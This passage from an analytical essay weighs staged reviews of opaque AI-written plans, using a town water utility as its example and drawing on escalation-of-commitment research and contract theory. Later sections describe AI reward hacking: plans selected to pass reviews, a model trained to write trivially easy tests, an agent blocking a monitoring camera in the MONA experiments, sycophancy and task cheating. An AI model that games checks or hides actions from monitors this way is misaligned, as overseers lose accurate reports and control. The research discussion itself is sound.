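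But the utility can also reduce the exit cost. If keeping the old valves, the old settings and a trained crew cut the cost of leaving late from 40 to 10, the plan with a late review would be worth 12. That is 8 more than with the middle date, so the utility could spend up to 8 on staying ready to go back. When budgets are set, storing obsolete valves is likely to look like waste, especially while the new ones are working well.

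### When commitment helps

So far, commitment has been a cost. Some plans, however, succeed only if other people believe that the operators will finish them.

Drazen and Helpman (1987), in *Stabilization with Exchange Rate Management under Uncertainty*, studied governments trying to stabilize their economies in two stages. In the first, the government slows the fall of its currency but leaves a budget deficit in place. Later it must either close the deficit or give up managing the exchange rate. They examined how different choices in the second stage affect the economy during the first. People who set prices or decide what currency to hold must consider what the government will do next, so the first stage can go badly because they doubt the government will follow through. A review of the first stage's results would then partly measure those doubts.

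The water plan could have this feature if it relied on factories installing their own storage tanks to reduce demand at peak times. A factory won't buy a tank if it expects the utility to abandon the plan at the review and keep the reservoirs. If factories hold off for this reason, the engineers will find at the review that peak demand hasn't fallen, and they will stop the plan because of a failure that the review itself caused.

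Suppose that promising to finish, with no review, would raise the chance of a sound result from 50% to 70%. The plan would then be worth 12, compared with 9 for a staged plan with free exit and a review that is right 80% of the time, so the utility should give up its checkpoint. The two options break even when the promise raises the chance of a sound result to 68%, so it has to change other people's behavior a great deal to justify giving up the review.

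This case weakens quickly if unsound plans are dangerous. The committed utility finishes an unsound plan 30% of the time, and the staged one 10%. If an unsound plan does damage worth more than 15, the checkpoint is better again. Closing a town's reservoirs could easily do that much damage.

As a middle course, the utility could keep the review but promise to compensate the factories if it stops. If this reassured them as much as an unconditional promise would, the plan would have a 70% chance of being sound and would be worth about 24 before compensation. The utility would stop 38% of the time, so it could promise up to about 31 in compensation and still do better than by committing fully. Above 31, it should finish even after a bad review, which makes the offer effectively an unconditional promise.

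Cantarelli concedes that early commitment can be useful because it can force a decision and limit delay. Anyone arguing for commitment should specify whose behavior it will change and by how much. "We must show that we are serious" could be used to justify any project, and operators who don't understand their plan should be especially slow to accept that argument from the AI system that wrote the plan.

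### A test before each stage

Before starting a stage, the operators can work out how bad the news at the next checkpoint would have to be for them to stop. They need three figures: what they would still have to spend to finish, what it would cost to leave, and what the completed plan is worth if it is sound. They should stop if

chance that the plan is sound < (cost left to finish − exit cost) ÷ value if sound

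In the water example, 90 remains to be spent after the first stage and a sound plan is worth 160. If leaving is free, the engineers should stop whenever the chance of success falls below 90/160, or about 56%. They should subtract any exit cost from the top of this fraction, so they should stop below 49% if leaving costs 12, and below 20% if it costs 58. If leaving costs 90 or more, no bad news would justify stopping. If an unsound plan would also do damage, they should add the damage to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which makes stopping easier to justify.

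They can then ask whether the review could plausibly produce news that bad. It might not if the trial is short, the measurements are noisy and the AI system's predictions were easy to get right. In that case the review won't change whether they continue, and the engineers should treat the stages on either side of the checkpoint as one stage. If they aren't willing to approve both now, on what they already know, they should reduce the exit cost before they begin.

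The engineers are better able to calculate the exit cost than to judge the plan, because the exit cost depends mostly on the old network, which they understand. They can ask a contractor for a firm price to restore it, assuming the AI system won't help. They should ask again before every stage, because the price will change as crews move on and suppliers close. They also have to include what they have promised to other people.

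Suppose a contractor offers to restore the valves and software for 12, and a rehearsal in one district goes well. The first stage then passes the test, and the plan is worth 3 with a review that is right 80% of the time. The sale of the reservoir land is different because by then the utility has little left to spend, and a replacement reservoir might cost more than the whole plan. Only the prospect of serious damage would justify building one, and if the first clear sign of such damage is a drought, the town will run short of water long before the new reservoir is full.

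## Why do people carry on after a bad review?

The water plan is worth starting only if the engineers usually stop after a bad review. With an exit cost of 12, the plan becomes worthless once they continue after about one bad review in eight.

Engineers who carry on after a bad review may be showing escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. This differs from lock-in, where continuing is the better choice.

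### Staw's two divisions

In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 students at the University of Illinois made financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million. They then saw five years of results, in which either the division they chose had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two. The other students made only this second decision, after reading that another financial officer had made the first.

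Students gave more money to the originally chosen division if they had chosen it themselves, and more if it had done badly. They gave the most when both were true. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people put more money into a failing choice to avoid admitting it was wrong.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had less clear results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, followed Staw's procedure closely with 400 people online. After bad results, those who had made the first choice gave their division $8.4 million on average, while those who had inherited the choice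 gave it $7.0 million, which agrees with Staw. But after good results the averages were $11.5 million and $9.0 million, so both groups gave less after bad results than after good ones, and making the first choice raised later investment in both cases.

*Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) offers a possible explanation for this pattern, which is that people keep investing in an option because they like it. In its two experiments, people who were responsible for a choice liked it more, and responsibility had no further effect once the analysis controlled for this preference. People with no responsibility who happened to prefer the same option reinvested about as much. Someone who picks consumer products probably believes in them, and a few bad years don't remove that belief. If this is right, a new manager who likes the AI system's plan may persist with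 it for as long as the manager who approved it would.

In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in how people searched for information after a decision went badly. Avoiding bad news therefore doesn't seem to be why people persist. The finding makes it more likely that any bias lies in how they interpret the information.

Researchers have proposed so many other causes that *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to compare the theories behind them. One possible cause is a dislike of waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* successfully repeated two of three earlier studies on this, and participants in one of them rated minimizing waste as their most important reason. But waste can't be the whole explanation, because in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and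 Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people persisted more after putting in effort even when stopping would waste nothing. They also persisted more after a partner had put in effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decision.

### Investors, phones and a nuclear plant

Students and online volunteers risk nothing by admitting a mistake. Venture capitalists have experience, competitors and a strong financial interest in dropping bad companies. They also invest in rounds, so they can stop between payments. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) studied their investments in the United States between 1989 and 2004. Venture capital firms were less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had taken part in, even though expected returns declined with each round.

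The declining returns count against the explanation that exits are rarer in later rounds simply because the weakest companies have already gone. Guler also did qualitative research on the investment process, which points to politics inside the firms and pressure from co-investors and the limited partners who supply a fund's money. Safeguards against one person's bias can bring in more people with interests of their own. A utility that adds the contractor and the mayor's office to its review committee might have a better informed discussion but find it harder to stop the project.

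In Guler's dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, venture firms also differed in their ability to end failing investments, but not in their ability to manage successful ones. The ability to end failing investments predicted long-run performance, and firms with more experience and fewer spare resources were better at it.

*Stage-Gate Escalation* describes a case closer to the utility's reviews. The phone maker Sony Ericsson put new products through a series of formal reviews meant to keep its early commitments small. At the early reviews, too much was uncertain for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Better information arrived later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing and had little encouragement to update the case. When somebody did revise it downward, the project got more attention from the organization, which appears to have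 made cancellation less likely. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that a bad review can sometimes bring a project more support.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how far escalation can go. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) reports that the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. According to News 12's *Power of the People*, the company had planned to finish in 1977. That year it moved the date to 1980, when the estimated cost was above $1 billion. A consumer advocate who later chaired the company's successor recalled that the company constantly asked to raise customers' rates to pay for construction. In March 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shook public confidence in nuclear power.

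The company kept building for another decade. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to a New York State agency for one dollar. Federal regulators issued an operating license six weeks later (Lochbaum, 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). By then the company had spent more than $5 billion on a plant that never produced electricity for sale, and the state spent nearly $1 billion more to decommission it.

Ross and Staw studied an organization because almost all earlier research had looked at individuals. They concluded that the case supported a model in which escalation develops over time. But the case is extreme, and the company's persistence may not have been purely a psychological error. A company that can charge its customers for construction has less reason to stop than one that pays for everything itself. And if the managers believed their 1977 estimate, they expected to spend at most about $1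 billion more. Continuing might have been sensible if that estimate had been right, but the final bill was some $4 billion higher. The managers had good reason to distrust the estimate, because it was already more than thirteen times the original one, even if inflation accounted for part of the increase.

### When continuing makes sense

*Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a process of "rational escalation", although economists often treat any attention to past spending as a fallacy. Similarly, the utility that got bad news was right to finish because it had only 30 left to pay.

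The table shows the water plan as its chance of being sound and its remaining cost both fall. The assumptions are that abandoning the plan is free and that an unsound plan only wastes money. A sound plan is still worth 160.

| Cost left to finish | Chance of success needed to continue | Engineers' estimate of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 65% |
| 90 | 56% | 58% |
| 45 | 28% | 30% |
| 15 | 9% | 10% |

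The engineers are right to continue every time, because the expected return is always slightly more than the remaining cost. By the last column, they are still paying for a plan that was likely to work when they began and now almost certainly won't. An outsider who saw only that column would think they were being irrational.

The defense of carrying on fails if the plan is dangerous. If an unsound plan would also do damage worth 90, the engineers with 15 left to pay would need a 42% chance of success to justify continuing, and they have only 10%. The smaller the remaining cost, the more the decision depends on the damage that finishing might do, such as closing a town's last reservoir.

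In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people can have several good reasons to respond to past spending. Past spending may carry information about a project, and people have reputations to protect. It also leaves people with less money and time to start something else. For example, a utility that has used up its borrowing limit on new valves may no longer be able to afford the repair program it passed over.

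Experiments support the point about reputation. Across four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who didn't. Without an earlier investment, the ratings reversed. So a manager who finishes the water plan may be rationally protecting their career at the town's expense. McAfee and colleagues' argument is more reassuring when the person who gains the reputation also bears the cost.

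Sticking with a choice can also make sense when neither option is clearly better. According to a summary by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie suggest that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and that keeping to a choice then gives them consistency and stability. The engineers might be unable to say whether lower bills are worth a smaller reserve. If so, changing their minds at every checkpoint could do more harm than either choice. This is a reason to stop reopening a close question of values, but not to carry on when the meters show that the network is failing.

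### Telling good reasons from bad ones

The cleanest way to detect a sunk-cost error is to change what people have spent while keeping everything else the same. *Mnemonomics* (2011) describes a classic experiment in which Arkes and Blumer sold theater season tickets at three randomly selected prices. The plays were equally good whatever the ticket had cost. When people who paid more attend more often, neither the quality of the plays nor the money still to pay can explain the difference.

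The utility can give the decision to someone who doesn't know how much it has already spent. That person would see the cost of finishing, the cost of stopping and the latest measurements. If the outsider would stop and the engineers want to continue, the engineers should be able to name something the outsider is missing, such as a promise to the factories or a fact about the old pipes, and not just how far the project has come. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' results suggest choosing an outsider who doesn't already like the plan.

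The engineers can also check whether the remaining cost is falling. Suppose they had 90 left to pay, have since spent 45, and now learn that finishing will cost another 80 instead of 45. They now need a 50% chance of success to justify continuing, up from the 28% they had expected to need at this point. A project like Shoreham can seem nearly finished for years because the estimated total cost keeps rising as money is spent.

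An organization with many projects can check its record to see whether its spending after bad reviews returned more than it cost, but a utility with one plan has no such record. Such a record is partly why Guler's finding looks more like error than like the rational escalation Adner describes. Each round of venture funding is a new investment, not the last part of a fixed bill, and later rounds had lower expected returns.

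Stopping can also be a mistake. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish managers who persist with failing products from managers who abandon promising ones too early. In their experiments with innovation managers, these two kinds of earlier failure had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment to their next project.

### What changes when nobody understands the plan

None of these experiments varied whether people understood why a plan should work, so any effect of not understanding this is an inference. The most likely effect follows from the engineers' difficulty in telling an expected setback from a failure.

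Suppose the engineers think the plan has a 70% chance of being sound, and leakage then rises sharply. If they understood the plan, they might know that a sound plan would cause such a rise only 10% of the time, and an unsound one 60% of the time. Their estimate would fall to 28%, and they would stop. But they don't understand the plan, and the AI system tells them that leaks often rise at this point. They can't rule that out, so they guess that a sound plan would cause the rise half the time. Their estimate then falls only to 66%, which is above the 56% they need to continue when leaving is free and 90 remains to be paid.

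If the same thing happened at each later checkpoint, and the remaining cost didn't fall, the engineers would stop only after the fourth setback. Engineers who understood the plan would have stopped after the first. The engineers in this example reason correctly from what they know, and they aren't protecting a reputation or trying to recover lost money. But their behavior would look just like escalation, and engineers who were escalating could give the same explanation.

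*Mnemonomics* suggests another risk. It explains the sunk-cost bias as a way of compensating for limited memory. People who have forgotten why they started a project can treat what they spent on it as a sign that they once had good reasons. This shortcut could be useful if they understood the project at the time, but the water engineers never knew the reasons for theirs. The $10 million they spent reflects how much they trusted the AI system, so if they later treat it as evidence about the network, they will be counting that trust twice.

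Opacity could also make stopping easier. People seem to persist partly because they prefer the option they chose, and engineers who didn't choose the plan may not be very attached to it. They can also blame the AI system without admitting a mistake of their own. This is less true of the manager who bought the system and told the council to rely on it. Whether opacity makes stopping easier or harder probably depends on who runs the review.

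### Would a language model stop?

The utility might give the review to a second AI system. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested whether a language model escalates. They used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025; much stronger models have since been released. Their first study ran an adapted version of Staw's experiment 2,000 times. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that went to the division funded first, alongside the results from Dhanda and colleagues' participants.

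| Who made the first choice | Results | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same decision maker | Good | $11.5m | $14.4m |
| The same decision maker | Bad | $8.4m | $4.7m |
| Someone else | Good | $9.0m | $14.2m |
| Someone else | Bad | $7.0m | $5.2m |

The model followed the results much more closely than people did. After bad results it gave slightly less to a division it had chosen itself, which is the opposite of what Staw found. This is encouraging for a reviewer, although the model had clear financial figures for both divisions.

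In the second study, the model advised an executive and never supported putting more money into a failing division. However, according to the paper, it supported only 12.6% of proposals to move money out of a failing division, but 85.8% of proposals to move money out of a successful one. Those answers don't show good judgment, and may reflect a problem with how the study classified them.

The figures behind Barkett and colleagues' most striking result don't fit together. In their study, pairs of models exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results. They report that 46.2% of pairs escalated when one model was in charge and the other advised, compared with 99.2% when the two were equals. If those rates are right, they are a serious warning against review by committee. But the paper also says that about 68 pairs in each group would be expected to escalate if rank made no difference, whereas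 its reported rates imply 182, with 68 not escalating. The two categories may have been swapped, in which case the equals almost never escalated.

In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce, and was paying a child's college tuition. Over 2,000 runs, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, not with the same scenario without the pressures, so they can't separate the effect of past commitment from that of the stock options. The model may just have played a self-interested character well. Even so, a utility that wants an independent review has little reason to have its reviewing model play someone whose career depends on the reservoirs closing.

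## Can a plan be built to pass every review?

A review that is right 80% of the time lets through one unsound plan in five, assuming that a plan's faults are unrelated to the review. If the AI system has merely misunderstood the old pipes, whether its mistakes show at the checkpoint depends on where they are and how well the engineers look. But if the system's training favored plans that pass reviews, its unsound plans will tend to be ones that reviews miss.

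A plan can be built to pass its reviews and then fail without anyone intending it. Suppose a company sells water plans written by its AI system. The company learns within months whether a plan passed the customer's first review, but it would have to wait years to see how the finished network copes with a drought, so it trains the system on the first reviews. At first the system writes two types of plan equally often. Solid plans disrupt the supply early on and pass 60% of first reviews. Showy plans raise the water pressure quickly and pass 90%, but they fail in a drought. If each new version of the system writes the two types in the proportions that passed last time, the ratio of showy plans to solid ones grows by half with every version. After five versions, 88% of the plans are showy, and after ten, 98%.

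None of these plans contains a lie, and a system with no concept of a review could produce them. They are still a problem for the engineers at the checkpoint. The value of 9 for the staged plan with free exit assumed that only 20% of unsound plans pass the review. If 40% pass, the staged plan is worth nothing.

A developer could also select plans openly, by running each candidate through an accurate simulation of the first review and sending the utility only those that pass. If half the candidates were sound, 80% of the plans sent would be sound. But the real review would then provide no new information. Engineers who started with an 80% estimate that a plan was sound, and treated a successful review as new evidence, would raise that estimate to 94% by mistakenly counting the same test twice.

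### Entrepreneurs who need another round

Economists have studied people who do this deliberately. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modeled an entrepreneur whose investor can abandon the project between rounds of funding. The entrepreneur can make abandonment less likely by improving the short-term results, which Cornelli and Yosha call window dressing. So the investor's option to stop gives the entrepreneur a reason to distort the signal that the investor will use to decide.

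An earlier version of the paper, Cornelli and Yosha (1997), *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, found that if the investor holds an ordinary mix of debt and shares, the entrepreneur will always manipulate the signal. The remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. If the results look very good, the investor is more likely to convert and take a large part of the company. Manipulating the signal then still protects the entrepreneur from closure, but they risk losing part of their stake.

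Suppose the entrepreneur ends up with 10 if the project continues and the investor doesn't convert, 4 if the investor converts, and nothing if the investor closes the project.

| Results | Chance of closure | Chance of continuing without conversion | Chance of conversion | Entrepreneur's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30% | 60% | 10% | 6.4 |
| Window-dressed | 10% | 40% | 50% | 6.0 |

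The entrepreneur does slightly better by being honest. If the investor couldn't convert, the entrepreneur would get 7 on average from honest results and 9 from window-dressed ones. Conversion only discourages window dressing on the right terms. If it left the entrepreneur with 6 instead of 4, window dressing would be more profitable again.

This remedy suits an opaque plan because it doesn't require the investor to detect any manipulation. The utility could include a similar term in its contract with the company that supplies the AI system. An unusually good first stage might entitle the utility to a guarantee, under which the company pays for emergency water if the finished network runs short in a drought. A company that knew its early results were misleading would not want to trigger the guarantee. But the company that trained its system on first reviews doesn't know that its plans produce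 misleading early results, so the guarantee wouldn't deter it and would at most give it a reason to find out.

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) works out the best contract for a multistage project when only the worker can see how it is going and the funder has to rely on the worker's reports. The funder guarantees money up to a certain date. If the worker reports progress at that date, the funder sets a fairly short, hard deadline for finishing. If not, the funder puts the project on probation until the worker reports progress. During probation, the project may end at random, with the same risk at every moment.

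Setting a short deadline after a worker reports good news makes a false report unattractive. Suppose a project needs two breakthroughs, and each month of work has a 10% chance of producing the next one. A worker who falsely reports the first breakthrough still has two to make before the deadline, and so is less likely to finish in time than a worker who reported truthfully and has only one left.

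| Time allowed after the report | Honest worker finishes | Lying worker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | 11% |
| 12 months | 72% | 34% |
| 24 months | 92% | 71% |

A liar with two years to finish has a good chance of catching up before anyone notices, but if the deadline is six months, an honest worker is about four times as likely to succeed as the liar. The shorter deadline protects the funder, but it also cuts off some honest workers who needed more time.

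The contract works only if the funder can recognize a finished project. The water utility can't do that, because a network that will fail in a drought looks finished as soon as the last pipe is connected. A short deadline would only hurry the engineers into closing the reservoirs.

People who advise on a project may also want it to last. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, studied an organization whose expert adviser knows more about the project than it does and wants to stay employed. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches, so delay costs the adviser money. A utility that pays a consultant by the month to interpret the AI system's plan instead pays the consultant more the longer the project lasts.

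All these contracts work by changing what a person or company stands to gain. The utility can use them with its suppliers and advisers. But an AI system has no shares or salary, so the nearest equivalent is its training.

### Does it help if the AI system only plans?

The utility's AI system writes plans and leaves the work to people, so it can't directly rig a trial. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this removes very little of the danger. On this view, people who follow a plan put it into effect just as machines would. If the plan calls for opening a valve, the result is the same whether a plumber or a motor turns it.

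*AGI Ruin*, a list by MIRI's Yudkowsky of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, argues that people can't make such a system safe by checking its outputs. Those outputs take effect through a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspection whether the effects will be good. If people couldn't have made a plan themselves, it depends on something the system knows and they don't, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold even if the drawing were accurate.

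*AGI Ruin* also points out that people who rate an AI system's work make predictable errors. A system that learns to produce whatever they rate highly will learn to exploit those errors. The showy plan is one example of this. Yudkowsky adds that a system that understands its situation could choose its outputs to deceive people.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on the same dispute, argues that the danger lies in the search for powerful plans, because it is hard to specify a search that excludes the disastrous ones. The problem therefore arises even with an oracle that only outputs plans that would work, not just with an AI that decides and acts.

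Critics answer that a search for plans doesn't need an aim of its own. A chess program finds strong moves without aiming to get them played. A planner could likewise score each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, and ignore what would happen if somebody read it. The scoring would then not favor plans that flatter their readers. If the best plan began with "mislead the engineers about the reservoirs", the engineers would see that step when they read the plan and would not carry it out.

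The critics are right that it matters what the planner searches for. A planner that looks for the network that would supply the town best can be wrong, but its errors aren't selected for getting past the checkpoint, as they are when it looks for the plan most likely to win approval. But a developer has to train the planner somehow. Rewarding any plan that sounds effective may lead the system to propose things that nobody would want to do, while rewarding only plans that people are willing to carry out favors plans that look good to them. And a search with no aim of its own can still return a harmful plan if its score leaves something out, such as the water pressure at the hospital.

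Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback, disputes a different part of Yudkowsky's argument, the claim that people couldn't verify such a system's proposals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Christiano argues that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in nearly every field of research and development, and that people can also learn a lot from experiments and failures before they face a decision they have to get right the first time.

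The two agree on more than this suggests. Christiano doubts that people could build a reward function that an arbitrarily capable system could safely maximize. He also worries that companies could build valuable AI products without solving the problem, so ordinary trial and error might not force them to solve it in time. A later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, attributes most of its disagreement with Christiano to one question, whether solutions are generally easy to verify.

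The definition of an opaque plan partly answers that question, since the operators can't verify such a plan on paper. Christiano's argument still helps with the parts they can test. The engineers can't design the new control software, but they can see whether it keeps the pressure steady. They won't know whether the network can survive a drought until there is one. Checking also gets harder when someone has selected the work for passing checks. An auditor who finds most of the errors in ordinary accounts might find a much smaller share in accounts chosen from thousands because earlier auditors had approved them.

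### Training on approval instead of results

If training causes the problem, a developer could change what the training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In single-step reward hacking, a single undesired action is enough to earn the high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns it only through several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not enough on their own.

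Suppose a developer trains a water-planning system in a simulator. The system first chooses where to put the pressure meters and then runs the network. It is rewarded for good readings and low electricity use. It could put all the meters beside the pumping stations, where the pressure is always high, and then save electricity by letting the pressure fall in the outer districts. Meters in those districts would reveal the drop, and putting them all beside the pumping stations gains the system nothing unless it later lets the pressure fall.

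Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this strategy because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. It looks for the actions that maximize

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, *r*₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts off everything after the first term. In place of the later rewards, it adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the future:

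*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits. In the meter example, the rewards might look like this, with γ equal to 1.

| Where the meters go | Reward now | Later reward | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the town | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
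| Beside the pumping stations | 4 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The overseer notices nothing wrong with either choice and gives both the same approval. Ordinary training still favors the trick, but MONA doesn't, because it never counts the later 10 toward the choice of meter sites. MONA therefore works here without anyone detecting the trick. It would fail if the system persuaded the overseer that meters beside the pumps were especially useful. An approval of 5 would give the trick a total of 9, against 8 for the honest choice.

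Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say that a system has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. It has this incentive when a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward credited to that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run from each action through every later state to every later reward, so the system has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval are credited to an action, so the system has an incentive to control those two and the state its action directly produces, but nothing later. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer.

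The theorem covers what training rewards and doesn't guarantee how a system will behave. A system might bring an unwanted strategy from earlier training, or by chance find one whose first step looks good. Farquhar and colleagues consider finding one by chance much less dangerous than training that searches for one.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

They tried the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model rated the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

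In this setup, ordinary training can reward the model for writing easy tests. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. Ten tests that all use triangles with two equal sides would be valid and correct, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all. The model would get no penalty for the tests and full marks for the code. Under MONA, the reward for the code doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests, so the model gains nothing by making them easy.

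With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. The MONA model also tried this trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that it hadn't written, so a developer that looked only at the reward would have picked the wrong model. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method.

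The experiment is somewhat artificial. The original model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what it learned. In another two-step setting, involving loan applications, ordinary training also produced an unwanted strategy that MONA avoided.

A third setting, which allowed longer sequences, is a small grid where a simulated agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a block going in. The agent is supposed to push in one block, but it can use a block to obstruct the camera's view and then push in both. Pushing in the second block raises the agent's score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

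An agent trained to look only one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one block as intended. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With poor approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead might not finish the task, so agents had to look further ahead to perform well. Even with large errors, there was a planning distance at which the agent did the job without blocking the camera.

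That result is less reassuring for the water plan, because the engineers lack two advantages the researchers had. The researchers calculated their approval from a strategy they already knew was good, then made that approval less accurate by a known amount. They could also see when the agent had blocked the camera, so they could tell which planning distance was safe.

Ordinary training doesn't always lead to such tricks, either. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers think the most likely explanation is a problem with the training setup, and they left the game out of their main results.

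### What MONA gives up

MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each expected test and prints the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. Closing the reservoirs would meet neither condition.

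The method also limits how good a system can become. Farquhar and colleagues show that a system trained with approval based on an expert's strategy can do at least as well as the expert, and possibly better. But they say MONA would probably miss moves like move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't see the point of such a move wouldn't approve of it, so a system trained with MONA would have little reason to learn it.

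MONA therefore mostly avoids opaque plans instead of making them safer to carry out. A utility that used a MONA-trained system would get a plan close to the simpler one that its engineers can check, and it would give up some of the best plans along with some of the worst. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They didn't recommend it for the systems available then, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

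The method also conflicts with a natural way of using checkpoints, because it works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens after the system acts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the cautious end, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the job themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI system continues the work. At the other end, the overseer lets the whole plan run in the real world and bases the approval on the result, which brings back ordinary reinforcement learning and all its incentives.

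A prediction market falls somewhere in between. Suppose the overseer approves whatever traders expect to score well. The traders might notice that meters beside the pumping stations will produce excellent readings and bet on that, without mentioning that nobody would want the meters there. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it.

Staging, by contrast, is valuable because the engineers see what happens. They can keep this benefit by using the results to decide whether to continue, as long as the developer doesn't use them to reward the system. The engineers could still give the system the meter readings as information for its next plan. But the developer would be giving up a cheap source of training data, and the engineers might have no way to check that it wasn't training on the results. Customers can create the same pressure without any training. If utilities buy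 only from companies whose earlier plans passed their first reviews, companies with showy plans will win more contracts.

Training the AI on whether customers finish its plans, instead of whether the plans pass review, wouldn't solve the problem. It could favor plans that quickly become hard to abandon, because engineers who can't easily back out will continue even after a bad review.

### Models that learn to please the grader

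The system in the example of the showy plans learned habits that happened to suit one kind of review. The engineers could catch many of its unsound plans by measuring something else. A system that had learned to work out what its grader wants and supply it would be harder to deal with, because it could adapt to any review it knew about.

A mild form of this already exists. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained on human feedback can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear. MONA wouldn't prevent this, because a single flattering answer can earn the reward. If a planning system had this tendency, it would matter most where passing the review conflicts with the town's interests, such as when a three-month trial rewards high water pressure but the town needs water in August.

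Even occasional cheating can add up over a long project. Suppose the AI system has to complete 50 tasks to prepare the water plan. It has a 1% chance of cheating on each one, independently of the others, for instance by giving an answer that passes the developer's checks without doing the work. The chance that it cheats at least once is about 39%. If the chance on each task is 4%, the chance of cheating at least once is about 87%. Most of this cheating might do no harm. But if one of the tasks is to forecast how long the town's water would last without the reservoirs, the engineers should have someone else check that forecast, even if the first stage goes well.

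## How well do step-by-step reviews of AI agents work today?

The water plan was worth starting only if its review would be right most of the time, and nobody has measured how often people are right about plans they can't evaluate. The closest evidence comes from AI agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, for example by running commands or sending emails. Agents often show the user a plan first, and many ask for permission before each action. Researchers have begun to measure how often people make the right decision at these small checkpoints.

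### Editing a plan and watching it run

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately. The 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out step by step in a simulator. One group had to accept whatever the agent did. Another could edit the plan, a third could correct the agent's actions along the way, and a fourth could do both. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had flaws.

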